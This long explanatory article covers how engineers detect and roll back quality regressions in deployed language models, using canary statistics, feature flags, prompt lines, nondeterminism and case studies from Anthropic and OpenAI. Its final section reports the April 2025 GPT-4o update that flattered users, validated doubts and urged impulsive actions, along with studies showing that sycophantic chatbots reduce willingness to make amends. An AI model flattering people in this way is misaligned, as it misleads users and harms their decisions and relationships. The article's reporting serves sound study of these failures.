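This assumes that someone can recognise every bad answer. No status code marks them, so developers often use a grader, usually another model, to flag them. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of answers, it adds about 240 false cases to each group. The engineers then see roughly 264 flagged answers in one group and 288 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. Each group would need about 1.8 million answers to make up for the grader's errors.

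People can reduce the problem by reading the flagged answers, about 550 in this case, and discarding the false positives, but this doesn't recover bad answers that the grader missed. If the grader catches only half of the bad answers, the required sample doubles to 480,000, even if it flags no good ones.

The table applies the rule to several faults. The rates are illustrative, and the last column assumes each group receives 10,000 requests an hour.

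| Fault | Old version | New version | Requests per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server errors | 0.1% | 20% | 40 | 15 seconds |
| Refusals | 2% | 4% | 1,200 | 7 minutes |
| Output in a broken format | 0.5% | 1% | 4,800 | 29 minutes |
| Rare misbehaviour, perfect grader | 0.01% | 0.02% | 240,000 | 1 day |
| Rare misbehaviour, grader with 0.1% false flags | 0.11% | 0.12% | 1.8 million | 7.5 days |

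These numbers are minimums. The rule treats every request as independent, but several messages from one user often succeed or fail together. The relevant traffic may also be a fraction of the total. If a fault appears only in conversations about medicine, only those conversations count towards the sample. At LinkedIn, 60% of experiments affected fewer than a tenth of active users.

If a canary release produces no bad cases in *n* independent trials, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. It holds because the probability of seeing no bad cases at a true rate of *r* is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. After 30,000 conversations with no harmful answer, for example, the upper bound is about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 10,000 harmful ones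 daily.

A canary release works well for catching model faults that are common and that software can recognise. It can catch crashes and slow answers with the same measurements that a web service uses. A rise in refusals is also easy to detect, because most refusals use similar wording. When a model should return structured data, a program can try to parse each answer and count the failures. Frequent errors in arithmetic or code will also show up if the developer has a reliable way to check the results.

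A canary can miss even a common fault if its metrics don't reflect it. According to InfoQ, one of the serving faults in Claude in August and September 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. With a reliable grader, a few dozen answers per group would have been enough to detect a fault that common. Anthropic already used small canary groups, but its tests missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Sending more traffic to the canary also would not reveal a fault that users rate highly, or a harm that appears only after the canary ends.

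## Feature flags, system prompts and other switches

Engineers often control a canary or a staged rollout with a feature flag, a setting that turns a behaviour on or off without installing new software. The program contains both the old and new code and checks the flag to choose between them. The flag can have one value for everyone or vary by user. To show a feature to 1% of users, a program can divide each user's ID number by 100 and turn the feature on when the remainder is zero, so the same people get it on every visit.

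Feature flags let a team install a change without exposing anyone to it. The team can put unfinished code on every server with its flag off, turn the flag on weeks later, and turn it off again if something breaks. Going back is quick because the old code is still on the servers.

In *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, Hodgson (2017) sorts flags into four kinds. A release flag hides a feature until it is ready and should rarely last more than a week or two. An experiment flag assigns users to groups to compare two versions, and it keeps the same settings for the hours or weeks the comparison needs. An operations flag is for emergencies, such as when an online shop under heavy load turns off its product recommendations because they take a lot of computation to generate. Some services keep a few operations flags permanently as kill switches. A permission flag gives a feature to certain people,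 such as paying customers, and may last for years.

### Counterparts in AI products

AI products have switches that serve the same purposes. Most change the text or settings sent with a request, or choose which model receives it, without changing any model's weights.

| Switch | Similar flag | What switching back restores | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the system prompt | Release or operations | The earlier instructions, from the next message on | Earlier answers in the conversation, which the model still reads |
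| Default reasoning effort | Operations | The earlier balance of speed and thoroughness | Work already done at the other setting |
| Personality preset (a tone the user picks from a menu) | Permission | The earlier tone | Users' attachment to the preset |
| Router's choice of model | Experiment or operations | The earlier model, if it is still running | Conversations the other model has already shaped |
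| Safety filter | Permission | The earlier limits on what users can get from the model | Answers that users already have |

The safety filter on Claude Fable 5 is a more elaborate switch. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Selected security organisations got the same underlying model, called Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic also planned to offer some biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry filter off and the cybersecurity filter on.

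A permission switch works only if the operator can tell who should have access. On 12 June, new US export controls required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two models, including Fable 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

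The classifiers are also trained models, so updating one can cause regressions. Fable 5 came back with a retrained cybersecurity classifier that closed a gap in the old one but flagged more harmless coding requests. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for the biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic rolled forward in both cases, since restoring an earlier classifier would have brought back the gap or the false alarms.

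Hodgson advises teams to make every flag's current state visible to the people who run the service. Outsiders can need this information too. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers could not fully evaluate the model because the filter refused some of their questions or sent them to Opus 4.8. A score that included Opus 4.8's answers would have measured a mix of two models. Another safeguard, which applied to work on developing frontier language models, was at first invisible to users. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make this safeguard visible.

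### The Claude Code faults of spring 2026

In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code made its answers worse, although the models' weights stayed the same. Anthropic described the changes in a postmortem.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and a message in the program explained the change. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Most people stayed on the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see, and on 7 April the company rolled the default back to high. Anthropic had correctly predicted a small loss of quality from its tests but misjudged how much users would mind it.

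The change of 26 March affected the record of the model's reasoning, which Claude Code normally sends back with each request so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic caches recently used text to make it cheaper to process again, but the cache drops a session that has been idle for a while. When a user came back after more than an hour, the system had to process the whole conversation again, so Anthropic wanted to delete the old reasoning once at that point to reduce the cost. A bug caused the program to keep deleting it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Each deletion also meant that the next request could not use the cached text, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

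The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested a public version. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause. On 10 April they rolled forward by releasing a version that fixed the bug.

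The last change came on 16 April, together with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. The model tends to write at length, which Anthropic says helps it with hard problems but produces more text to process. Engineers added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. The line passed several weeks of tests, but a broader check later showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

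This was a rollback of the prompt, although it reached users in a new version of the program. Opus 4.7 and the length limit had arrived on the same day, so the rollback gave users the new model without the limit for the first time instead of restoring an earlier combination.

A drop of this size is easy to miss. If a model passes about 70% of a test's tasks, engineers would need about 3,700 attempts with each prompt to reliably detect a fall of three percentage points, according to the sample-size rule used for canaries.

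InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit in which one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had become quicker to edit code without researching it first and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, though the postmortem does not confirm everything in her report. Another user claimed that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after the rollback. The quoted wording, "short and concise", differs from the line Anthropic withdrew, so the claim does not show that the rollback failed, but it does suggest that other lines also encouraged brevity. Anthropic says that the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes.

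Anthropic then said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes intended for one model would apply only to that model, unlike the length limit, which had also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. More staff would use the exact public version. Riskier changes would also get wider tests, gradual rollouts and waiting times, known as soak periods.

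The broader evaluations would probably have caught the problem with the length limit. They would have helped less with the effort setting, where Anthropic already knew of the small loss, but a gradual rollout could have brought in complaints while most users still had the old default. The reasoning bug is harder to guard against, because staff on the public version would have seen it only after leaving a session idle for an hour, and the display experiment might still have hidden the result.

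### Testing switches together

A program with ten on/off flags has 1,024 possible combinations of settings. Hodgson argues that a team does not need to test them all, because most flags do not affect one another. The team should above all test the combination it expects to release. It should also test that combination with the new flags off, in case it has to go back, and many teams add a test with every flag on. Anthropic's staff often fell short in testing the release combination, because they used versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one.

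Switches that control a language model are less likely to be independent than flags in an ordinary program, which usually govern separate pieces of code. The lines of a system prompt all enter the same computation, so any of them can affect any answer.

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested prompt changes on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Stricter instructions about output format helped both models extract data from text. But some general rules that a developer might add to any prompt made the models worse at answering from supplied documents with proper citations. In the worst case, Qwen 2.5 went from passing 26 of 30 cases to 9 when the rules came at the end of the user's message. The effects varied with the model and the position of the rules. The study used only 30 cases per task and two old models, so it cannot show how common such losses are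 in current products, but a fall from 26 to 9 is much too large to attribute to chance.

A prompt can also stop suiting the model when the model changes. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that this model writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI suggests developers reconsider instructions to "be concise". Claude Opus 5 checks its own work without a reminder, and instructions to verify results written for earlier models make it check too much, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A developer who deletes "be concise" for a new model and later rolls back to the old one will get long answers again unless they also restore the line.

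Settings can change a model's results even more than a prompt does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which models play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, much as the Claude Code bug did, and dropped the oldest part of the history when it grew too long. With this software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the long history instead of cutting it, the same model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports a combined score for the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

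An evaluation result therefore applies to a model with particular settings, and a developer who changes the settings needs to test again. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists three models, six levels of reasoning effort and three options for handling earlier reasoning, which makes 54 combinations, not counting different prompts. The post recommends testing the current effort level and the one below it, a compromise similar to Hodgson's.

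### Suppressing a behaviour and removing it

When a software team has finished with a flag, it can remove the old behaviour by deleting the flag and the code it turned off. Hodgson recommends doing this promptly and cites Knight Capital, where a reused flag activated an old function, as a warning. A developer cannot delete a model's habit this way because no separate piece of code produces it. A line in the system prompt can suppress the habit, but the tendency remains in the weights and can appear wherever the line is missing.

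To curb Claude Opus 4.7's wordiness, a line in Claude Code's prompt limited the length of its responses, but outside developers who sent requests directly to the model never had that line in their prompts. Anthropic had also trained the model to be briefer, but the released version was still wordy. Training changes a model's weights but may only partly reduce a habit. OpenAI likewise used a prompt line to curb a model's habit of mentioning goblins.

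Filters suppress abilities in a similar way. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks when its classifiers blocked them. Anthropic said that Mythos 5, the same model with that filter lifted, had the strongest cybersecurity skills of any model at the time. Testing Fable 5 with its filter on therefore measures the filter's protection and shows little about what the model could do if the filter failed.

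Suppression is still useful because a developer can apply or withdraw it within hours. But the developer has to keep the line or filter in every product that uses those weights, and an engineer who tidies the prompt may bring the old behaviour back by deleting a line that seems unnecessary. Developers can check for this before users see it by running the model without the line, as Anthropic did when it looked for the cause of the complaints. If the behaviour returns, the line was only suppressing it. If it doesn't, the disposition may be gone, or the test may not have included the situations that trigger it.

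## Varying outputs and what counts as a regression

A program that fails on a certain input will usually fail on it again, so an engineer can repeat the input to confirm the bug and, later, the repair. A language model, however, may answer a question badly once and well the next time, even when nothing has changed. Engineers therefore need a different way to decide whether an update has made a model worse and whether a rollback has helped.

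### Why the same question gets different answers

Engineers call a system nondeterministic when the same input can produce different outputs. For language models, the word covers random sampling, small numerical differences in the servers' calculations, and unannounced changes by the provider.

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software deliberately picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

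A model's answers can vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test that gave an open Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting. The test produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, and the model evidently gave them almost equal probabilities, so a tiny numerical difference could change which one it chose and therefore the text that the rest of the answer built on.

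The difference comes from rounding, as it can between two training runs, because the order of the additions varies. Thinking Machines Lab found that when a finished model generates text, this order depends on the size of the batch in which the server processes a request. With a small batch, the software may split one sum among several processors to keep them all busy. With a large batch, it can give each processor whole sums. The arithmetic behind one user's answer therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The lab also found that the variation is not caused by a chip's processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. When the researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, they got exactly the same result every time.

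The researchers then rewrote these calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. The change made the service slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, has since adopted the approach, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

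Rounding matters most for models that reason at length before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a small rounding difference early on can change such a model's line of reasoning and affect its accuracy.

A provider can also change the serving software, prompt or settings without changing the model's name. According to Anthropic, the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 did not affect developers who sent requests directly to the same models, so one model name gave different results in different products. Most of what outsiders know about such changes comes from companies' own accounts of faults, so others may have gone unreported.

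Sampling and batching make a model's answers vary even when its typical behaviour stays the same. An unannounced change can alter that typical behaviour, but a user who has seen only a handful of answers can't distinguish this from ordinary variation.

### Regressions as changes in a distribution

For any question, a model version has a distribution of outputs, meaning the answers it might give and the probability of each. A regression is a change in this distribution that makes bad answers more likely. If the old version answers a question badly 5% of the time and the new version does so 10% of the time, that is a regression, even though both versions usually answer well.

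A service's failure rate is Σ *w*(*x*)*p*(*x*) over all questions *x*, where *w*(*x*) is the question's share of the traffic and *p*(*x*) is the probability that the version answers it badly. The rate can rise because *p* has changed, which is a regression, or because users have started to ask harder questions, which changes only *w*. Engineers can distinguish the two by keeping a control group on the old version.

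A single bad answer is weak evidence of a regression. In the example above, the new version is only twice as likely as the old one to produce it. If engineers think there is a 10% chance that an update caused this regression, and they test the update with one question chosen in advance, a bad answer should raise their estimate to only about 18%. Screenshots from users are harder to interpret, because people share the answers that went wrong, and a large service produces some of those every day even when nothing has changed.

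Engineers also can't count on seeing the failure again. If a question fails 5% of the time, ten repeats have about a 60% chance of showing no failures, and engineers need 59 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For the same reason, ten good answers in a row after a rollback don't show that the fault is gone. The test server may also be less busy than the one the user reached, so it will batch requests differently.

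To establish a regression, engineers have to run many prompts repeatedly on both versions and compare the failure rates. For rare faults, this takes samples as large as those a canary release needs.

### Negative flips

A new model can have a lower failure rate overall and still be worse for some of its users. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's successes that the new model loses:

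negative flip rate = Pr(new wrong | old right)

Suppose a company tests an old model and a new one on 1,000 tasks. The old model solves 750 and the new one solves 800, but the new model fails 60 that the old one solved.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 690 | 60 | 750 |
| Old model wrong | 110 | 140 | 250 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The negative flip rate is 60/750, or 8%. The totals alone, 750 and 800 tasks solved, would show only that the rate was between 0 and 27%, because anywhere from 0 to 200 tasks could have been lost.

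A user who depends on one of the 60 lost tasks will see the update as a regression, even though the model's overall score has risen by five percentage points. A rollback would restore those 60 tasks and lose the 110 that only the new model solves. Rolling back makes sense only if the 60 matter more than the 110, for example because they involve medical advice or a program that a customer runs every day.

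Some flips are only sampling noise. Suppose the old model always solves 700 of the 1,000 tasks, never solves 200, and solves each of the other 100 half the time. It will solve about 750 in any run. If the company runs the same model again, it will fail about 25 of those 750, an apparent flip rate of 3.3% without any update. A company should therefore measure how often the old model's results change between runs before attributing flips to the new model.

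In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs that could identify negative flips while a model is in use. They studied six updates, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, on six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. In one flip, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and the new one chose the howler monkey. They took one answer from each model at temperature zero to avoid sampling noise. This makes the labels cleaner, but chatbot users usually get sampled answers, which may flip at different rates.

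The simplest warning sign was low confidence, meaning that the new model gave its own answer a low probability. Other signs compared the two models, for example by measuring how much more probable the new model's answer was under the new model than under the old one. The researchers scored each sign by how often it ranked a random flip above a random case that had not flipped, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then checked whether the other signs helped identify flips beyond what confidence could do alone.

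No sign worked best on every type of task. Confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Comparisons between the models helped most often with harder mathematics and with code, where a model can confidently write a fluent program that still fails its tests. Combining several signs rarely beat the best single one. The old model's low confidence predicted flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions but hardly at all on code, so the flips were not just questions that had been hard for the old model.

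Flips are harder to predict in a live service, where nobody knows which questions the old model would have got right. Sheng and Lu tested the new model's confidence as a predictor on one multiple-choice benchmark. It scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on questions the old model had answered correctly, but only between 0.59 and 0.63 on all questions. A likely reason is that low confidence also marks questions that both models get wrong, which are not flips.

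The researchers also tried a partial rollback, in which the 10% of requests with the highest predicted risk went back to the old model. The results were mixed:

| Update and benchmark | Flips caught using confidence | Flips caught by comparing models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, school mathematics | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, short programs | 15.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming functions | 0% | 29.4% |

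Of these cases, only the comparison method on the Gemma update clearly raised overall accuracy, by 1.8 percentage points, or about three of the benchmark's 164 problems. In the other cases, the old model lost about as many correct answers as it recovered, or more. The researchers also chose the better sign after seeing the results, which a company could not do in advance. A company using this method would have to keep both models running.

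All the models were open and small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none used an extended reasoning phase. The study shows that improved models can lose earlier successes, but it can't show how often this happens in the much larger models behind today's chatbots.

A model can also become less consistent while its score improves. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) tested small text classifiers with trivial input changes that should not affect the result. On one benchmark, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%. But on 7,513 examples that both versions classified correctly, inserting extra spaces left 69% of the old version's results unchanged, compared with 45% of the new version's. Chatbots may be less sensitive to spacing, but developers can test them the same way by rewording a question and checking that the answer stays the same.

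### Claude's serving faults of August and September 2025

In August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. When the complaints became more frequent and persistent late in the month, Anthropic investigated and found three overlapping bugs, which it describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

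| Fault | Models affected | Began in 2025 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Corrected router, released from 4 September |
| Wrong characters and broken code in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Rollback of the server configuration by 2 September |
| Software sometimes missed the most probable tokens | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | Rollback from 4 September, then a more exact method |

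The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic among servers unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting peaked at only 0.18% of requests made through Amazon's cloud and under 0.0004% of those made through Google's.

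Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's later messages would probably go there too. This concentrated the harm on fewer users. If each message had a separate 16% chance of misrouting, about 83% of ten-message conversations would include at least one misrouted message. If the router chose once for the whole conversation, 16% of conversations would have all ten messages misrouted and the rest would have none. The total number of misrouted messages would be the same, but some users would find Claude consistently worse while others saw nothing wrong, which helps explain why the reports contradicted each other.

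The configuration fault affected servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, and occasionally caused them to give high probabilities to tokens that had no place in the answer. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. This kind of test needs little statistical analysis, because a model that is working properly almost never switches to Thai in an English conversation for no reason.

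The third bug's history began in December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been masking a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method could return completely wrong results.

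This bug was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. The result could depend on which calculations ran just before or after, or on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed the problem as resolved for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 on 9 September. Three days later, Anthropic found that it had also affected Opus 3 and rolled back the code there. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but they reverted the change there as a precaution.

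Anthropic's canary groups, benchmarks and spot checks missed the decline, partly because Claude tends to recover from isolated mistakes. Anthropic said it had also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the faulty answers. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change.

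An overall average can easily hide a fault of this kind. Suppose Claude normally fails 30% of difficult tasks and a misrouted request fails 40%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.08 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 5 million answers per group under the canary rule. If engineers compared the two types of server directly, about 360 answers from each would be enough. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, which can reveal routing errors that tests on a separate system would miss.

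A routing error at OpenAI in June 2025 was much easier to notice. A faulty network rule sent requests from outside developers to the wrong service, and most requests of that type failed outright. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) reports that engineers removed the rule and restored service within 13 minutes. Anthropic's misrouted requests still produced plausible answers, and a month passed before Anthropic released a fix.

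Anthropic attributed the decline in Claude's answers to infrastructure alone, and none of its fixes replaced a model's weights. Restoring older weights would not have helped, because the router would still have sent some requests to the wrong servers and the same faulty software would have chosen tokens from the older model's probabilities. Rolling back a server configuration and a piece of code did help with two of the bugs. A company that restores the previous model after every complaint about quality could lose the new model's improvements without fixing the actual fault.

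Exact tests can catch some serving faults that benchmarks miss. InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which run one piece of a program on inputs with known answers. Finding the most probable tokens in a list has a known answer, and Anthropic's example of the bug gave the right result on an ordinary processor. But a test could have caught the bug only if it used the batch sizes and configurations that triggered it.

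A provider that makes its serving software deterministic can record a model's answers to a fixed set of questions and check that they are identical after each software change. However, many harmless speed improvements change how numbers are rounded, which can change the answers, so engineers would still have to find out whether the new answers were worse.

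## When live metrics reward the fault

More data helps engineers find a fault hidden by random variation, but only if the fault lowers the score they are watching. Some faults raise the score, and more data then makes engineers more confident that the faulty model is better.

### Noisy metrics and wrong-way metrics

A metric can be noisy, meaning it varies by chance around the correct value, or wrong-way, meaning it improves when the model gets worse. Thumbs-up ratings can be both, since they vary from day to day and can rise because a model has started to flatter people.

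The measured change in a rating has three parts: the effect of better answers, the effect of anything else that users reward, and random error. With *n* ratings in each group, the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The other two parts don't depend on *n*, and the rating alone doesn't show how large each one is.

Suppose an update makes a chatbot's advice worse but more flattering, and its thumbs-up rate rises from 70% to 72%. The table shows what engineers would conclude if they measured exactly that difference.

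| Ratings per group | 95% confidence interval for the change, in percentage points | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.0 to +6.0 | No clear change |
| 10,000 | +0.7 to +3.3 | The update is better |
| 1,000,000 | +1.9 to +2.1 | The update is certainly better |

Only the smallest test leaves the engineers in doubt, and their doubt is justified. A metric that measured the fault directly would need very little data. If the update raised the share of flattering answers from 10% to 20%, then by the sample-size rule for canaries, about 200 answers per group would be enough to detect the change, provided that a grader can recognise flattery reliably.

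### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a well-documented example. It made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The model flattered users or agreed with them too much, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a much fuller account on 2 May.

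The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

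Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests how this could happen. A standard reward model learns from pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so OpenAI seems to have trained a separate model to predict these ratings. Lambert argues that training with several rewards raises whichever is easiest to raise. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, which is always the case with thumbs ratings.

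*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how OpenAI selected among versions. Engineers made many candidates and kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then compared versions in A/B tests, which give different versions to separate groups of users. A version called HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

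Unlike a canary, OpenAI's test picked a winner from several candidates, and if users reward flattery, the winner will tend to be one of the more flattering candidates. The test also wasn't independent of the training, because OpenAI had used thumbs ratings to train the update and used them again in its A/B tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

OpenAI's evaluations before the A/B test also generally looked good, but none in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

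Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says it had not explicitly told testers to look for sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees told them that the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, people at OpenAI had identified the problem before the release but had no score for it to weigh against the favourable ones. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

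The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained that ChatGPT's praise was absurd. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt late that night and began the day-long rollback on Monday 28 April. Free users got the earlier version first, and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025).

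The earlier version, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not roll back further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

An older version might not have solved the problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, including a GPT-4o snapshot from November 2024, on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. OpenAI's rollback removed the latest increase in sycophancy but not any that existed before it.

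### Testing the case for release

OpenAI based its decision on a common argument, that the new version was safe to release because users in the test preferred it. That argument depends on three premises.

1. What users prefer is good for them.
2. The users in the test represent everyone the release will affect.
3. What users like now will still be good for them later.

Users' preferences are often a good guide to what benefits them. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Lambert says the withdrawn update may have been a better assistant for most tasks. Preferences are less reliable when people ask for advice about their own behaviour, because they may prefer the answer that excuses them.

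The final version of the study, published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each had an eight-round conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to endorse the participant's actions or to disapprove of them. People who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also felt 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

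These results show that people can prefer a chatbot that makes them less willing to make amends, but they don't show that making amends would always have been right. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, and nobody independently judged who was at fault. The other two experiments used imaginary conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person at fault. In those experiments, the sycophantic answer reduced willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%. None of the experiments had a neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may have come from the disapproving chatbot's effect.

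Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". A user who mistakes flattery for an impartial opinion has no reason to give it a thumbs-down.

Real ratings show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated, looking for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, or to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Ratings therefore seem to reflect only the harms that users notice. This evidence is observational, and each rating covers a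 whole conversation, so it can't show how the same user would have rated a different answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers for use in training. It favoured helpful, honest and harmless answers. When they used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the share of harmful answers of this kind hardly changed. A broader reward may therefore not encourage these answers the way raw thumbs ratings do, but it doesn't necessarily reduce them.

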